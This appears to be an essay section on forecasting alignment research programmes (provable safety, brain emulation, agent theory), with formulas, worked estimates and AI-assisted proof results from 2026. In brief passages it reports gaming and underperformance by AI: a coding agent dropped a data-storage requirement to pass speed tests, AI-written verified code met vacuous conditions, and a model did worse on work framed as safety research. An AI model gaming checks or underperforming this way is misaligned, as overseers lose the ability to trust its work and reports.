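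The length of the wait depends on the endpoint, even within one field. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) found that papers on responsible AI took more than eight years on average to reach patents but only about one year to reach public collections of code, although papers on fairness and accountability could take more than five. A new alignment method might also reach software long before it reached patents. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes a much longer wait for worldwide benefits, with 20 years from science to the most advanced technology and another 54 before that technology affects average health and income.

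### The chance of never finishing

T/(T + t) falls towards zero as t grows, so the rule takes for granted that somebody will eventually succeed. To drop that assumption, let q be the chance that the problem has no solution. The chance of still having no answer after t more years is then

q + (1 − q) × T / (T + t)

For a problem that has resisted ten years of work, even a small q changes the later dates a great deal.

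| Chance that no solution exists | P50 | P80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years | 40 years |
| 10% | 12.5 years | 80 years |
| 20% | 17 years | None |
| 50% | None | None |

Sevilla and Erdil note that a record of failure can't by itself show how likely it is that success is possible. No formula gives q, so a forecaster has to judge it from the problem, for example by asking whether a simpler version has a solution or whether nature already contains an example. Brain emulation has such an example in the brain itself, although that doesn't prove that anyone can scan one well enough. Agent theorists, by contrast, have no guarantee that the kind of theory they want exists.

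Once the forecaster has chosen q, further failure should raise it. If q is 20% today and nobody succeeds in the next ten years, it rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. After forty years without success, it is 56%. The increase is smaller for a forecaster who already expected a long wait. In one of Davidson's examples, 64 years of failure raise the chance that human-level AI is impossible from 20% to 29% if the first year of work had a 1% chance of success, but only to 21% if it had a 0.1% chance.

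A funder may also give up on a problem that is solvable. Suppose that each year a team has a 5% chance of success and its funder has a 5% chance of cancelling the work. Half of such programmes are cancelled before they succeed. The rest take ten years on average, rather than the twenty they would average without cancellations, because cancellation removes many of the programmes that would have succeeded late.

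## How far AI assistance could shorten these programmes

Past projects show how long research took when people did nearly all the work. AI now does some research tasks many times faster, but a whole programme speeds up much less, because the other tasks take as long as before. Suppose AI does a share p of the work s times faster, where p is the share of time that work took without AI. The whole programme then goes

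1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If p = 0.8 and s = 10, that is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the programme would go only five times faster, because people would still need as long for the other fifth. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors will help.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI 3 times faster | 10 times | 100 times | Instant |
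|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

If AI does 80% of the work (p = 0.8) ten times faster (s = 10), a ten-year programme would take 2.8 years. Making the AI ten times faster again would save only nine more months, while raising its share of the work to 90% instead would save eleven.

The formula assumes that using AI creates no new work. If people spent an extra year checking the AI's results, the ten-year programme would take 3.8 years and the speed-up would fall to 2.6. It also assumes that tasks are done one after another. When two tasks run side by side, speeding up the shorter one doesn't bring the end date closer.

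### Proofs that AI wrote in 2026

Provable safety has gained the most so far, because AI became very good at proving things in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November another group at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this version also passed every check.

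Alpöge guided Claude for months, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, whereas OpenAI's October results mostly needed a single prompt each. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9%. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes how a sign error in one manuscript also invalidated two others that relied on it. None of the three came with a Lean proof.

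We can't calculate a speed-up from these results, because nobody knows how long people would have taken. Fermat's Last Theorem allows a rough comparison. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to write a proof in Lean, with a five-year grant of £1 million. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote one in 11 days, about 1/166 of the grant's five years. At list prices, the computing would have cost about $300,000.

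A factor of 166 overstates the speedup, though, because Buzzard is following a more modern version of the proof and also promised to add reusable material to Mathlib and write a guide for human readers. Anthropic's 13 million lines can't go into Mathlib as they stand, because the library's reviewers don't accept reviews by AI and already have about 3,000 contributions waiting. The agents' first attempt also failed when they lost track of the project and stopped working together. The same models succeeded once they had a shared platform listing the statements they still had to prove.

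Software verification now takes less labour as well. The seL4 team needed 25 person-years for a kernel with 7,500 verified lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. The reported length of the proofs is 180 million lines in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) and a billion lines in Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026). Security properties cover less than seL4's full specification, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable.

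Security firms are combining AI with expert guidance. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a Linux program's entire run on an ordinary processor. The proof is about the machine code, so it holds even if the compiler has bugs. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

AI still fails on some larger pieces of software. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 43 software projects, where they have to write the code and prove that it meets every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects, but it didn't prove a single specification on the hardest ones. Agents tended to prove each requirement separately instead of building up the shared intermediate results they needed. The test dates from August, so newer models may do better, but it measures something close to what provable safety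 needs.

### Choosing what to prove

A proof is useful only if it proves the right statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The faulty version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, so it fails because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although it would not accept a proof of it.

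The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, because experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib. Other statements take far more work to write in Lean. The Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

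Readers also have to notice how much of a result the computer has checked. In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must be the standard sphere. Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to refute it. The papers go further, with an argument that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

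Sometimes a proof is evidence that the formal statement says what it was meant to say. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem whose Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who has carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

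That reasoning is much weaker for a safety specification, because leaving out a condition usually makes the proof easier. Suppose the infusion-pump team limits the size of each dose but forgets to limit how many doses the pump can give in an hour. An AI system would finish the proof sooner, but the pump could still give a fatal overdose. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a real case, involving tests rather than proofs, where a coding agent made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) covers similar failures in AI-written verified code, such as conditions that are true of any program.

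AI can also help with specifications. In the test by Ye and colleagues, agents could prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. The method finds specifications that are too strict or contradict themselves, but not ones that are too weak.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, specification and modelling become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, but Ammann reached a similar view at ARIA, which had by then dropped its own machine-learning work. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Some of these assumptions concern the physical world. No proof can show that a model of a power grid matches the real grid, so engineers have to check it by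 measurement. A specification may also set how much risk is acceptable, and Ammann wants the people affected to have a say in that.

If proving used to take 70% of a verification project and AI now does it 100 times faster, the whole project goes only 3.3 times faster, because the other 30% takes as long as before. Hurrying that remaining work can also backfire. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) is generally optimistic about AI, but warns that if people rushed to put all of mathematics into Lean and did it badly, they would be more likely to do lasting damage than good.

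### Agent theory once somebody has framed the question

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that future AI systems could take up a line of research if people had already described it well enough to ask for it. Even a hopelessly incomplete theory would then be useful, because researchers could give it to an AI system as a starting point instead of relying more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. The essay gives agent foundations as an example, since its results might otherwise be decades from practical use.

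Recent results in mathematics support part of this argument. Once a theorist has stated a conjecture precisely, an AI system has a fair chance of settling it. AI can also find mistakes quickly. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Similar help might have caught the fatal flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof before they announced it.

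Readers of the essay replied that somebody still has to tell good ideas from bad ones. One doubted that current agent theory is heading in the right direction. If it isn't, giving the theory to AI could entrench its mistakes. That reader also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do. Another objected that the AI systems doing the research might not be trustworthy.

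The objection about judging ideas seems the most serious. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the definitions it uses are useful. An AI system could produce a hundred candidate theories of agency in a week, each with valid proofs, and theorists would still have to work out which of them, if any, described real agents. Soares couldn't tell why MIRI's own project had failed, although he had followed it for years. If judging ideas takes half of a theorist's time and AI can't speed that part up, it can at most double the pace of the work. It could also slow the work down by producing more plausible errors than anyone has time to reject.

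Faster experiments might improve the theorists' judgment, though. Wentworth and Lorell's disappointing image editor took them three to four months. If coding agents could build one in a week, theorists would lose much less time to a wrong turn. One commenter thought that, if AI assistance is coming soon, a way to verify an approach is among the most important things to work on now. Nobody has an agreed test yet, but one such as Wentworth's imagined thermometer for abstractions would let AI do much more of the search without supervision.

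People also need time to understand what AI has found. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. A number theorist can use the Riemann hypothesis without reading the proof, but agent theorists would need to understand a theory that AI found, because MIRI's stated aim was to become less confused.

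### Digital and physical steps in brain emulation

In brain emulation, AI can speed up the digital steps, such as tracing neurons through images, proofreading the traces and fitting models to data. Preparing tissue, imaging it and recording from live animals are physical steps whose speed depends mainly on chemistry, biology and the number of machines.

The Wellcome Trust estimates that mapping a whole mouse brain might take 17 years, with imaging keeping 20 electron microscopes busy for about five of them, Schons reports. If the other twelve years were all digital work, infinitely fast AI would cut the total to five years, a speed-up of 3.4. Google's proofreading tool, which reduces human effort about 80-fold, would achieve almost all of that speed-up if it worked equally well on all twelve years of work. Further software improvements would then save less than two months, while buying 20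 more microscopes would save two and a half years.

AI also can't analyse signals that nobody has recorded. Schons estimates that recording every neuron in a mouse brain would take 14 billion measurements a second. The best optical methods can measure a million neurons about 20 times a second, so they would have to improve about 700-fold. AI might reduce the gap by inferring what some neurons do from their structure, but researchers would still need recordings to check the inferences.

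Schons expects AI to bring extraordinary acceleration in some places, but doubts that the gains will multiply along a pipeline with dozens of interdependent steps. The arithmetic supports this. If a pipeline has ten equally long steps and AI makes five of them ten times faster, the whole pipeline runs only about 1.8 times faster. Even if AI made every step ten times faster, the pipeline would run only ten times faster overall.

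The sceptical 2026 memo on brain emulation examines how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and removed every non-physical obstacle. It divides the work into three mostly sequential stages.

| Stage | Time | Why AI can't remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning how neurons compute and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 months | Each attempt needs a new scan and checks against behaviour |
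| Scanning and reconstructing a human brain | 2–4 months | Tissue needs weeks of chemical treatment, then imaging |

The stages add up to 7 to 20 months. In the memo, roughly six months is the very optimistic case, and the work could easily take more than twelve. Even that assumes around $10 billion of equipment. Scanning a human brain in one year would need about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory staff, and doing so in three months would need about four times as many of both.

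This is an inside view, so it probably leaves things out. For example, the three stages don't include building tens of thousands of microscopes. A cautious team might also want to test the method on monkeys first. On the other hand, good enough simulations could replace some of the experiments on living neurons, although they currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. A year or somewhat more is a plausible minimum with AI far more capable than today's, but it is weak evidence of how much current models can shorten the decades that Schons expects.

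### Measured productivity

Researchers have measured AI's effect on productivity most closely in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match, so the extra releases may have been less useful than the earlier ones.

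Amdahl's law is one possible explanation. If coding became 2.8 times faster and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36% of the work. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. But the data don't establish this, because AI may produce more code for the same result.

In an early 2025 trial, METR, the group that reviewed Anthropic's safety case, had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on their own open-source projects and randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though either difference could have been due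 to chance. Many developers had also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit.

Today's models are far better than those of early 2025, so the slowdown is out of date, but developers may still misjudge how AI affects their speed. That is a good reason to distrust a research team that says AI has made it three times faster, unless the team can point to results that arrived sooner.

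Gains in ordinary software may not carry over fully to alignment either, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some tasks framed as safety research.

### A range for each programme and stage

The table gives a range for how much AI could speed up each of the four stages of maturation, compared with doing the same work with 2024 tools. The ranges are based on judgement rather than measurement. The lower figures are for models about as good as those of late 2026, and the higher ones are for models that do nearly all the desk work while people still choose the goals and check the results.

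| Stage | Provable safety | Brain emulation | Agent theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the idea | 1.5–4 | 1–2 | 1–4 |
| Solving a small case | 3–20 | 1.2–2 | 1.5–5 |
| Bringing it to full scale | 1.5–6 | 1.3–3 | 1.2–4 |
| Adoption | 1–1.5 | 1–1.5 | 1–1.5 |
| Whole programme, if the stages were equally long without AI | 1.5–3.5 | 1.1–2.0 | 1.1–2.9 |

The highest figure is for small cases in provable safety, where the specification is short and a computer checks the answer. The Fermat result would justify a figure above 20 if proof were the only task, but someone also has to write and check the specification. The range is lower at full scale because the world model requires measurements and people have to agree on the specification. For brain emulation, the full-scale range depends mostly on cheaper tracing and proofreading, and more microscopes could shorten the full-scale stage as much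 as better AI could. The range for finding ideas in agent theory starts at 1 because AI may produce plausible errors as fast as it produces insights.

AI hardly speeds up adoption in any of the programmes. As Ammann points out, a proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it, and a regulator who didn't produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the real system. At the high end of the range for provable safety, adoption would take almost 60% of the remaining time. The completion criterion therefore matters even more with AI than without it. If the programme's purpose required only a full-scale working system, not its adoption, AI would speed it up by a factor of 1.8 to 6.4.

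Before dividing an estimate by any of these figures, a forecaster should check whether the estimate already allows for AI. Schons's five-year estimate for a mouse map already assumes the use of Google's proofreading tool, so dividing it by the whole speed-up would count the tool's gain twice. Wentworth's eight-year estimate dates from 2021, before language models could do much research, so it is better suited to the correction. But five of those eight years had passed by late 2026, and AI can shorten only the remaining work.

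## A complete estimate, worked and then revised

Each correction so far deals with one problem, but most programmes need several at once. Suppose a team sets out in January 2027 to build a tool that auditors can use to identify a trained AI system's goals. Its leaders say the work will take eight years, three for the theory and five for the engineering. (Wentworth split his own eight years the same way.) The completion criterion is that auditors outside the team can use the tool to find deliberately planted goals in at least nine out of ten test systems.

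### Adding the two stages

Researchers have looked for the theory for ten years without finding it. The forecaster therefore sets aside the leaders' three-year estimate and uses the rule for missing ideas, under which the chance of still having no theory after t more years is 10/(10 + t).

The engineering stage has a plan, so the forecaster keeps the five years and multiplies them by a schedule ratio. The ratio follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 1.5 and σ = 0.6, close to the record of British IT projects. This gives engineering a P50 of 7.5 years and a P80 of 12.4 years.

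There is a 23% chance that the theory arrives within three years and a 25% chance that the engineering takes no more than five. The chance of both is 6%. The programme can also finish on time if one stage is fast enough to make up for the other, so the forecaster has to count those combinations. One way is to divide the possible engineering times into five equally likely groups, take the middle time in each, and calculate how long that leaves for the theory.

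| Engineering takes | Left for theory by year 8 | Chance of theory in that time | Left for theory by year 20 | Chance of theory in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 4.5 years | 31% | 16.5 years | 62% |
| 5.5 years | 2.5 years | 20% | 14.5 years | 59% |
| 7.5 years | 0.5 years | 5% | 12.5 years | 56% |
| 10.3 years | None | 0% | 9.7 years | 49% |
| 16.2 years | None | 0% | 3.8 years | 28% |
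| Average | | 11% | | 51% |

With many more groups, the averages come to 11% and 50%. The leaders' date of January 2035 therefore has about one chance in nine of being met. The P50 is 20 years, or January 2047, and the P80 is about 50 years. Adding the two medians, 10 and 7.5 years, gives 17.5 years, which is too short because either stage can run over by far more than it can finish early.

### Adding help from AI

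Now suppose AI does 80% of the engineering ten times faster but doesn't help with the theory. The engineering as a whole is then 3.6 times faster and typically takes about two years. The chance of finishing by year 8 rises from 11% to 35%, and the P50 falls from 20 years to about 12.5.

Most of those 12.5 years are spent waiting for the theory. Even if engineering took no time, the P50 would still be ten years. The chance of finishing within the leaders' eight years reaches about even (51%) only if AI also doubles the pace of the theory. A team that relies on AI to meet its date should therefore explain how AI will help it find the theory.

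### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were in the first estimate, without AI.

| Change | Chance by year 8 | P50 in years | P80 in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 20 | 50 |
| Theory sought for 5 years, not 10 | 18% | 15 | 31 |
| Theory sought for 20 years | 7% | 30 | 89 |
| Sceptical prior of 75 years added | 2% | 94 | 349 |
| 20% chance that no such theory exists | 9% | 27 | None |
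| Median engineering ratio of 1.0 | 20% | 16.5 | 46 |
| Median engineering ratio of 2.0 | 6% | 23.5 | 54 |
| Narrower spread of ratios, σ = 0.3 | 8% | 18 | 48 |
| Wider spread of ratios, σ = 0.9 | 13% | 22 | 55 |
| AI makes engineering 3.6 times faster | 35% | 12.5 | 43 |

The estimate depends most on how hard the theory is assumed to be. Adding the 75 years that Davidson's list of ambitious technologies suggests moves the P50 from 20 years to 94, while doubling the engineering ratio from 1.0 to 2.0 moves it by only seven years. Davidson's list is short, so a careful forecaster would publish both the 20-year and 94-year rows and say which seems more believable.

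Engineering matters more for the early dates. The programme has little chance of finishing by year 8 unless the engineering is quick, no matter how soon the theory arrives. This is also why a wider spread of ratios raises the chance of finishing by year 8 while making the P50 later.

### Revising after a missed milestone

In January 2033, six years in, the team still has no theory. Its leaders say they now understand the problem much better and need three years for the theory and five for the engineering. They have moved the finish from 2035 to 2041, a delay equal to the six years already spent.

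The forecaster should move the P50 further. Researchers have now looked for the theory for 16 years, so the median remaining wait is 16 years, not ten. Adding the time for engineering gives a P50 of 26 more years, or January 2059. The P50 has moved twelve years, six because six years have passed and six because the failure to find the theory is evidence that it is hard to find. Under this rule, each year without the theory pushes the P50 back about two years.

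This should not be a surprise, because when the programme began, the chance that the theory would still be missing in 2033 was 10/16. The forecaster could have published the revised date at the start, stating that it would apply if the theory was still missing in 2033.

Some forecasters make the opposite mistake and subtract the time that has passed. In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that his eight years were "now down to 7", and cut the time in which he hoped the field could solve alignment from 10–15 years to 9–14. He believed the theory was ahead of schedule, which would justify a shorter wait. But the one result with a target date hadn't appeared, and subtracting a year for each year that passes doesn't account for that.

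If engineering is already late, however, moving the date by the time lost is roughly right. Under the log-normal distribution used here, the median time left is 7.5 years when engineering starts, 4.1 after five years of work, 3.7 after ten and 4.2 after twenty, so the tool can seem to be four years away for a decade. *The Cone of Uncertainty* describes the same pattern in software, where projects stay "90% done" for a very long time.

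The result depends on the tail of the distribution. The power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to IT schedules implies that a late project's median remaining time is about 35% of the time it has already taken, or 3.5 years after ten years and seven after twenty. Taleb gives a more extreme, hypothetical example in *The Black Swan*, which *Project delays and Extremistan* (2010) quotes. A project expected to take 79 days needs another 25 if it is unfinished on day 79, another 89 if it is unfinished on day 100, and another 149 if it is unfinished on day 119, so each day of delay adds about three days to the remaining time.

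Even when a task is going normally, its expected time left falls by less than a day each day. Foundation for Science and Technology's *On the effect of Black Swans on projects* gives the example of an activity expected to take another 50 days. Ten days later, the expected time left is probably a little more than 40 days.

Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, found that the range of uncertainty at the software company Landmark Graphics stayed almost the same throughout a project. Managers often assume that uncertainty also shrinks as a project advances. A reviewer should therefore be suspicious of a range that narrows every year when the team can't say what it has learned.

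### Revising after a met milestone

If the theory arrives in year 3, as the leaders promised, only the engineering remains. The P50 falls from year 20 to year 10.5 and the P80 from year 50 to about year 15.5. The chance of finishing by year 8 rises from 11% to 25%, so the original date is still unlikely. The theory's arrival is little evidence of whether five years is enough to build the tool.

A smaller success should count too. Suppose the forecaster lists, before the programme starts, a related problem that seems as hard as the missing theory and has resisted the same researchers for the same ten years. The team solves it in the first year. The record is now one success in 11 years instead of none. If such successes come at a constant but unknown rate, Bayes' rule puts more weight on the higher rates, and the chance of waiting more than t further years for the theory becomes

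(11 / (11 + t))²

The median wait then falls from 11 years to 4.6. The P50 including engineering moves from year 20 to year 15. If the team had failed to solve the problem, it would have moved to year 22.

The forecaster has to choose the problem in advance, because after a year's work any team can name something it has solved and call it as hard as the theory.

### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can learn most of what this calculation needs by asking the proponent six questions.

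1. What will an outsider be able to see when the work is finished?
2. Which steps does somebody already know how to do, and which need an idea that nobody has had?
3. How long have people looked for that idea, and how many of them were there?
4. Does the schedule already include contingency, an outside view or help from AI?
5. What will exist in twelve months, and how likely is it?
6. What did you forecast last time, and what happened?

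The answer to the fifth question should be a prediction that could fail, such as "By January 2028 the tool will find the planted goal in eight of ten small networks that outsiders have chosen." "Better understanding of goals" is too vague to be proved wrong. The result is more informative if the team also gives the prediction a probability, because a team that fails after giving 90% learns more about its own judgment than one that fails after giving 30%.

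Researchers sometimes make forecasts like this. In 2022 Wentworth put a 40% chance on alignment researchers converging, within one to two years, on mainly decoding the internal language of neural networks. The probability and the deadline are clear, but someone would still have to decide what "mainly" means. The reviewer should settle the meaning of such terms on the day the forecast is made, and write down the criterion, the probability, the name of the judge and how each result will change the estimate.

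The next step is to get independent estimates. *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, a guide from the US audit office (GAO), recommends in-depth interviews with people who know each area of the work, asking for the shortest, most likely and longest time remaining. For the invented programme, that means asking theorists about the theory and engineers about the tool. At least one of them should have turned down a job on the programme, because most people who joined are optimistic about it.

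None of them should see the leaders' eight-year estimate first. The UK government report on transport suggests that planners anchor on an early figure and then adjust it only slightly.

The same consultants recommend comparing the team's own risk analysis with the outside view, since a gap between them may mean the team has misunderstood its risks. Here the gap is 12 years. Seven come from the theory (ten years instead of three), 2.5 from the engineering, and 2.5 from adding the two distributions properly. The reviewer should therefore start by asking why the leaders expect the theory to take only three years. They may have a good answer, such as a partial proof that nobody outside has seen. Some evidence supports using both views, since forecasts that combined them beat either one alone for a bridge and for a set of eight car plants.

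The last step is to set a different stopping rule for each of the two stages. After T years of failure, the chance of finding the theory in the coming year is 1/(T + 1). If the theory would be worth 20 times what a year's search costs, the search is no longer worth funding after about 20 years of failure, which is year 10 of this programme. The programme has an even chance of reaching that point without a theory. A comparable success along the way roughly doubles the yearly chance, so the funder should then allow about twice as many years in total.

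Lateness alone is a poor reason to stop the engineering work. The median time left stays near four years for a long while, so the funder should ask whether the tool is still worth another four years of spending, whatever it has already cost.

A rule should also cover the case where the result loses its value. Until a colleague suggested it in 2025, Dalrymple hadn't considered that ARIA could abandon the selection of its machine-learning teams so close to the deadline. A written rule, such as "stop if general models are likely to do this anyway", would have alerted him to the option sooner.

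### Correcting twice, and other mistakes

A forecaster who knows about the planning fallacy can easily correct for it twice. If the leaders' five years of engineering already included an allowance for delays like those in past projects, the right median ratio would be 1.0 and the P50 would be 16.5 years. Multiplying by 1.5 would add 3.5 years for delays the leaders had already counted.

Transport planners avoid this by applying the correction to a base cost, which the UK government's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* defines as the cost without any adjustment for risk or optimism. Researchers rarely publish an equivalent figure. In Wentworth's case, it would be the private estimate of eight years, not the public odds.

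Double-counting selection is harder to spot. Past projects in a reference class also had to win approval, so their overruns already include the effect of choosing optimistic plans. A funder who moves the winning schedule towards the average of all proposals, and then multiplies it by the full overrun ratio from past winners, corrects for selection twice.

Planners can also find reasons to reduce a correction they need. A critic of the British high-speed railway HS2 wrote on a London School of Economics blog that the government started with the highest suggested allowance for optimism and then reduced it for each risk it planned to manage. But the overruns in the data come from projects whose managers also planned for risks, so such plans alone don't justify a smaller correction.

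The table shows what some common mistakes would do to the invented programme.

| Mistake | How to recognise it | Effect on the P50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a schedule that already allows for delays | The proponent had called it "conservative" | 20 years instead of 16.5 |
| Treating a missing idea as a late task | One ratio multiplies the whole plan | 12 years instead of 20 |
| Adding the medians of the stages | The total equals the sum of the P50s | 17.5 years instead of 20 |
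| Applying the AI speed-up to everything | The total falls by the full 3.6 times | 5.6 years instead of 12.5 |
| Subtracting elapsed time after a failure | The finish date never moves | In year 6, 14 more years instead of 26 |
| Moving the date by the time lost | The result is always equally far away | In year 6, 20 more years instead of 26 |

### The inputs for the three alignment programmes

For provable safety, forecasters know how much effort finished proofs took and when ARIA's funding ends, but they are guessing how large a world model has to be and how long people will need to agree on a specification. Ammann lists further unknowns, including how fast the methods will spread from cybersecurity to other engineering and whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A useful test for the next year is whether anyone outside the programme uses its common modelling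 language to describe a real system.

Brain emulation has the best-measured inputs, such as the number of neurons, the speed of microscopes and the price of a map, but the date still depends heavily on the budget. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) assumes $100 billion for a map of the human brain, which allows a little over $1 per neuron. On the long-run trend, the price would fall to that level in the early 2060s, about three decades before it fell to the one cent per neuron that a $1 billion budget requires.

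The guesses are about how neurons work. Forecasters should assume that working out a neuron's behaviour from its structure needs a new idea, because no amount of microscope time guarantees success. The fully proofread zebrafish map is a nearer-term test. The team had expected it in 2026, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as upcoming.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. An emulation based on the mouse's own wiring would need a map of the whole brain, and the American programme expects to have scanned only a thirtieth of one by 2028. Eon is therefore very unlikely to produce such an emulation by March 2028. It could still produce a simulation of 70 million neurons with partly guessed wiring, so a forecaster should record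 the forecast now and specify which of the two would count as success.

In agent theory, the only firm inputs are how long people have been looking for the missing theory and roughly how many of them there are. People disagree about whether the field has had a comparable success, and the estimate depends on the answer. If the field began with MIRI's 2014 agenda and has had no such success, the median wait is 12 years. If Wentworth and Lorell's theorem on natural latents counts as one, the median wait for the next falls to five years.

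The theory may also need several more ideas. Wentworth and Lorell have at least one possible test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the mathematics. In the 2024 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth hoped that natural latents could lead to a much better fluid simulator, though several weeks of work had produced nothing notable. Anyone could compare such a simulator with existing ones for speed and accuracy.
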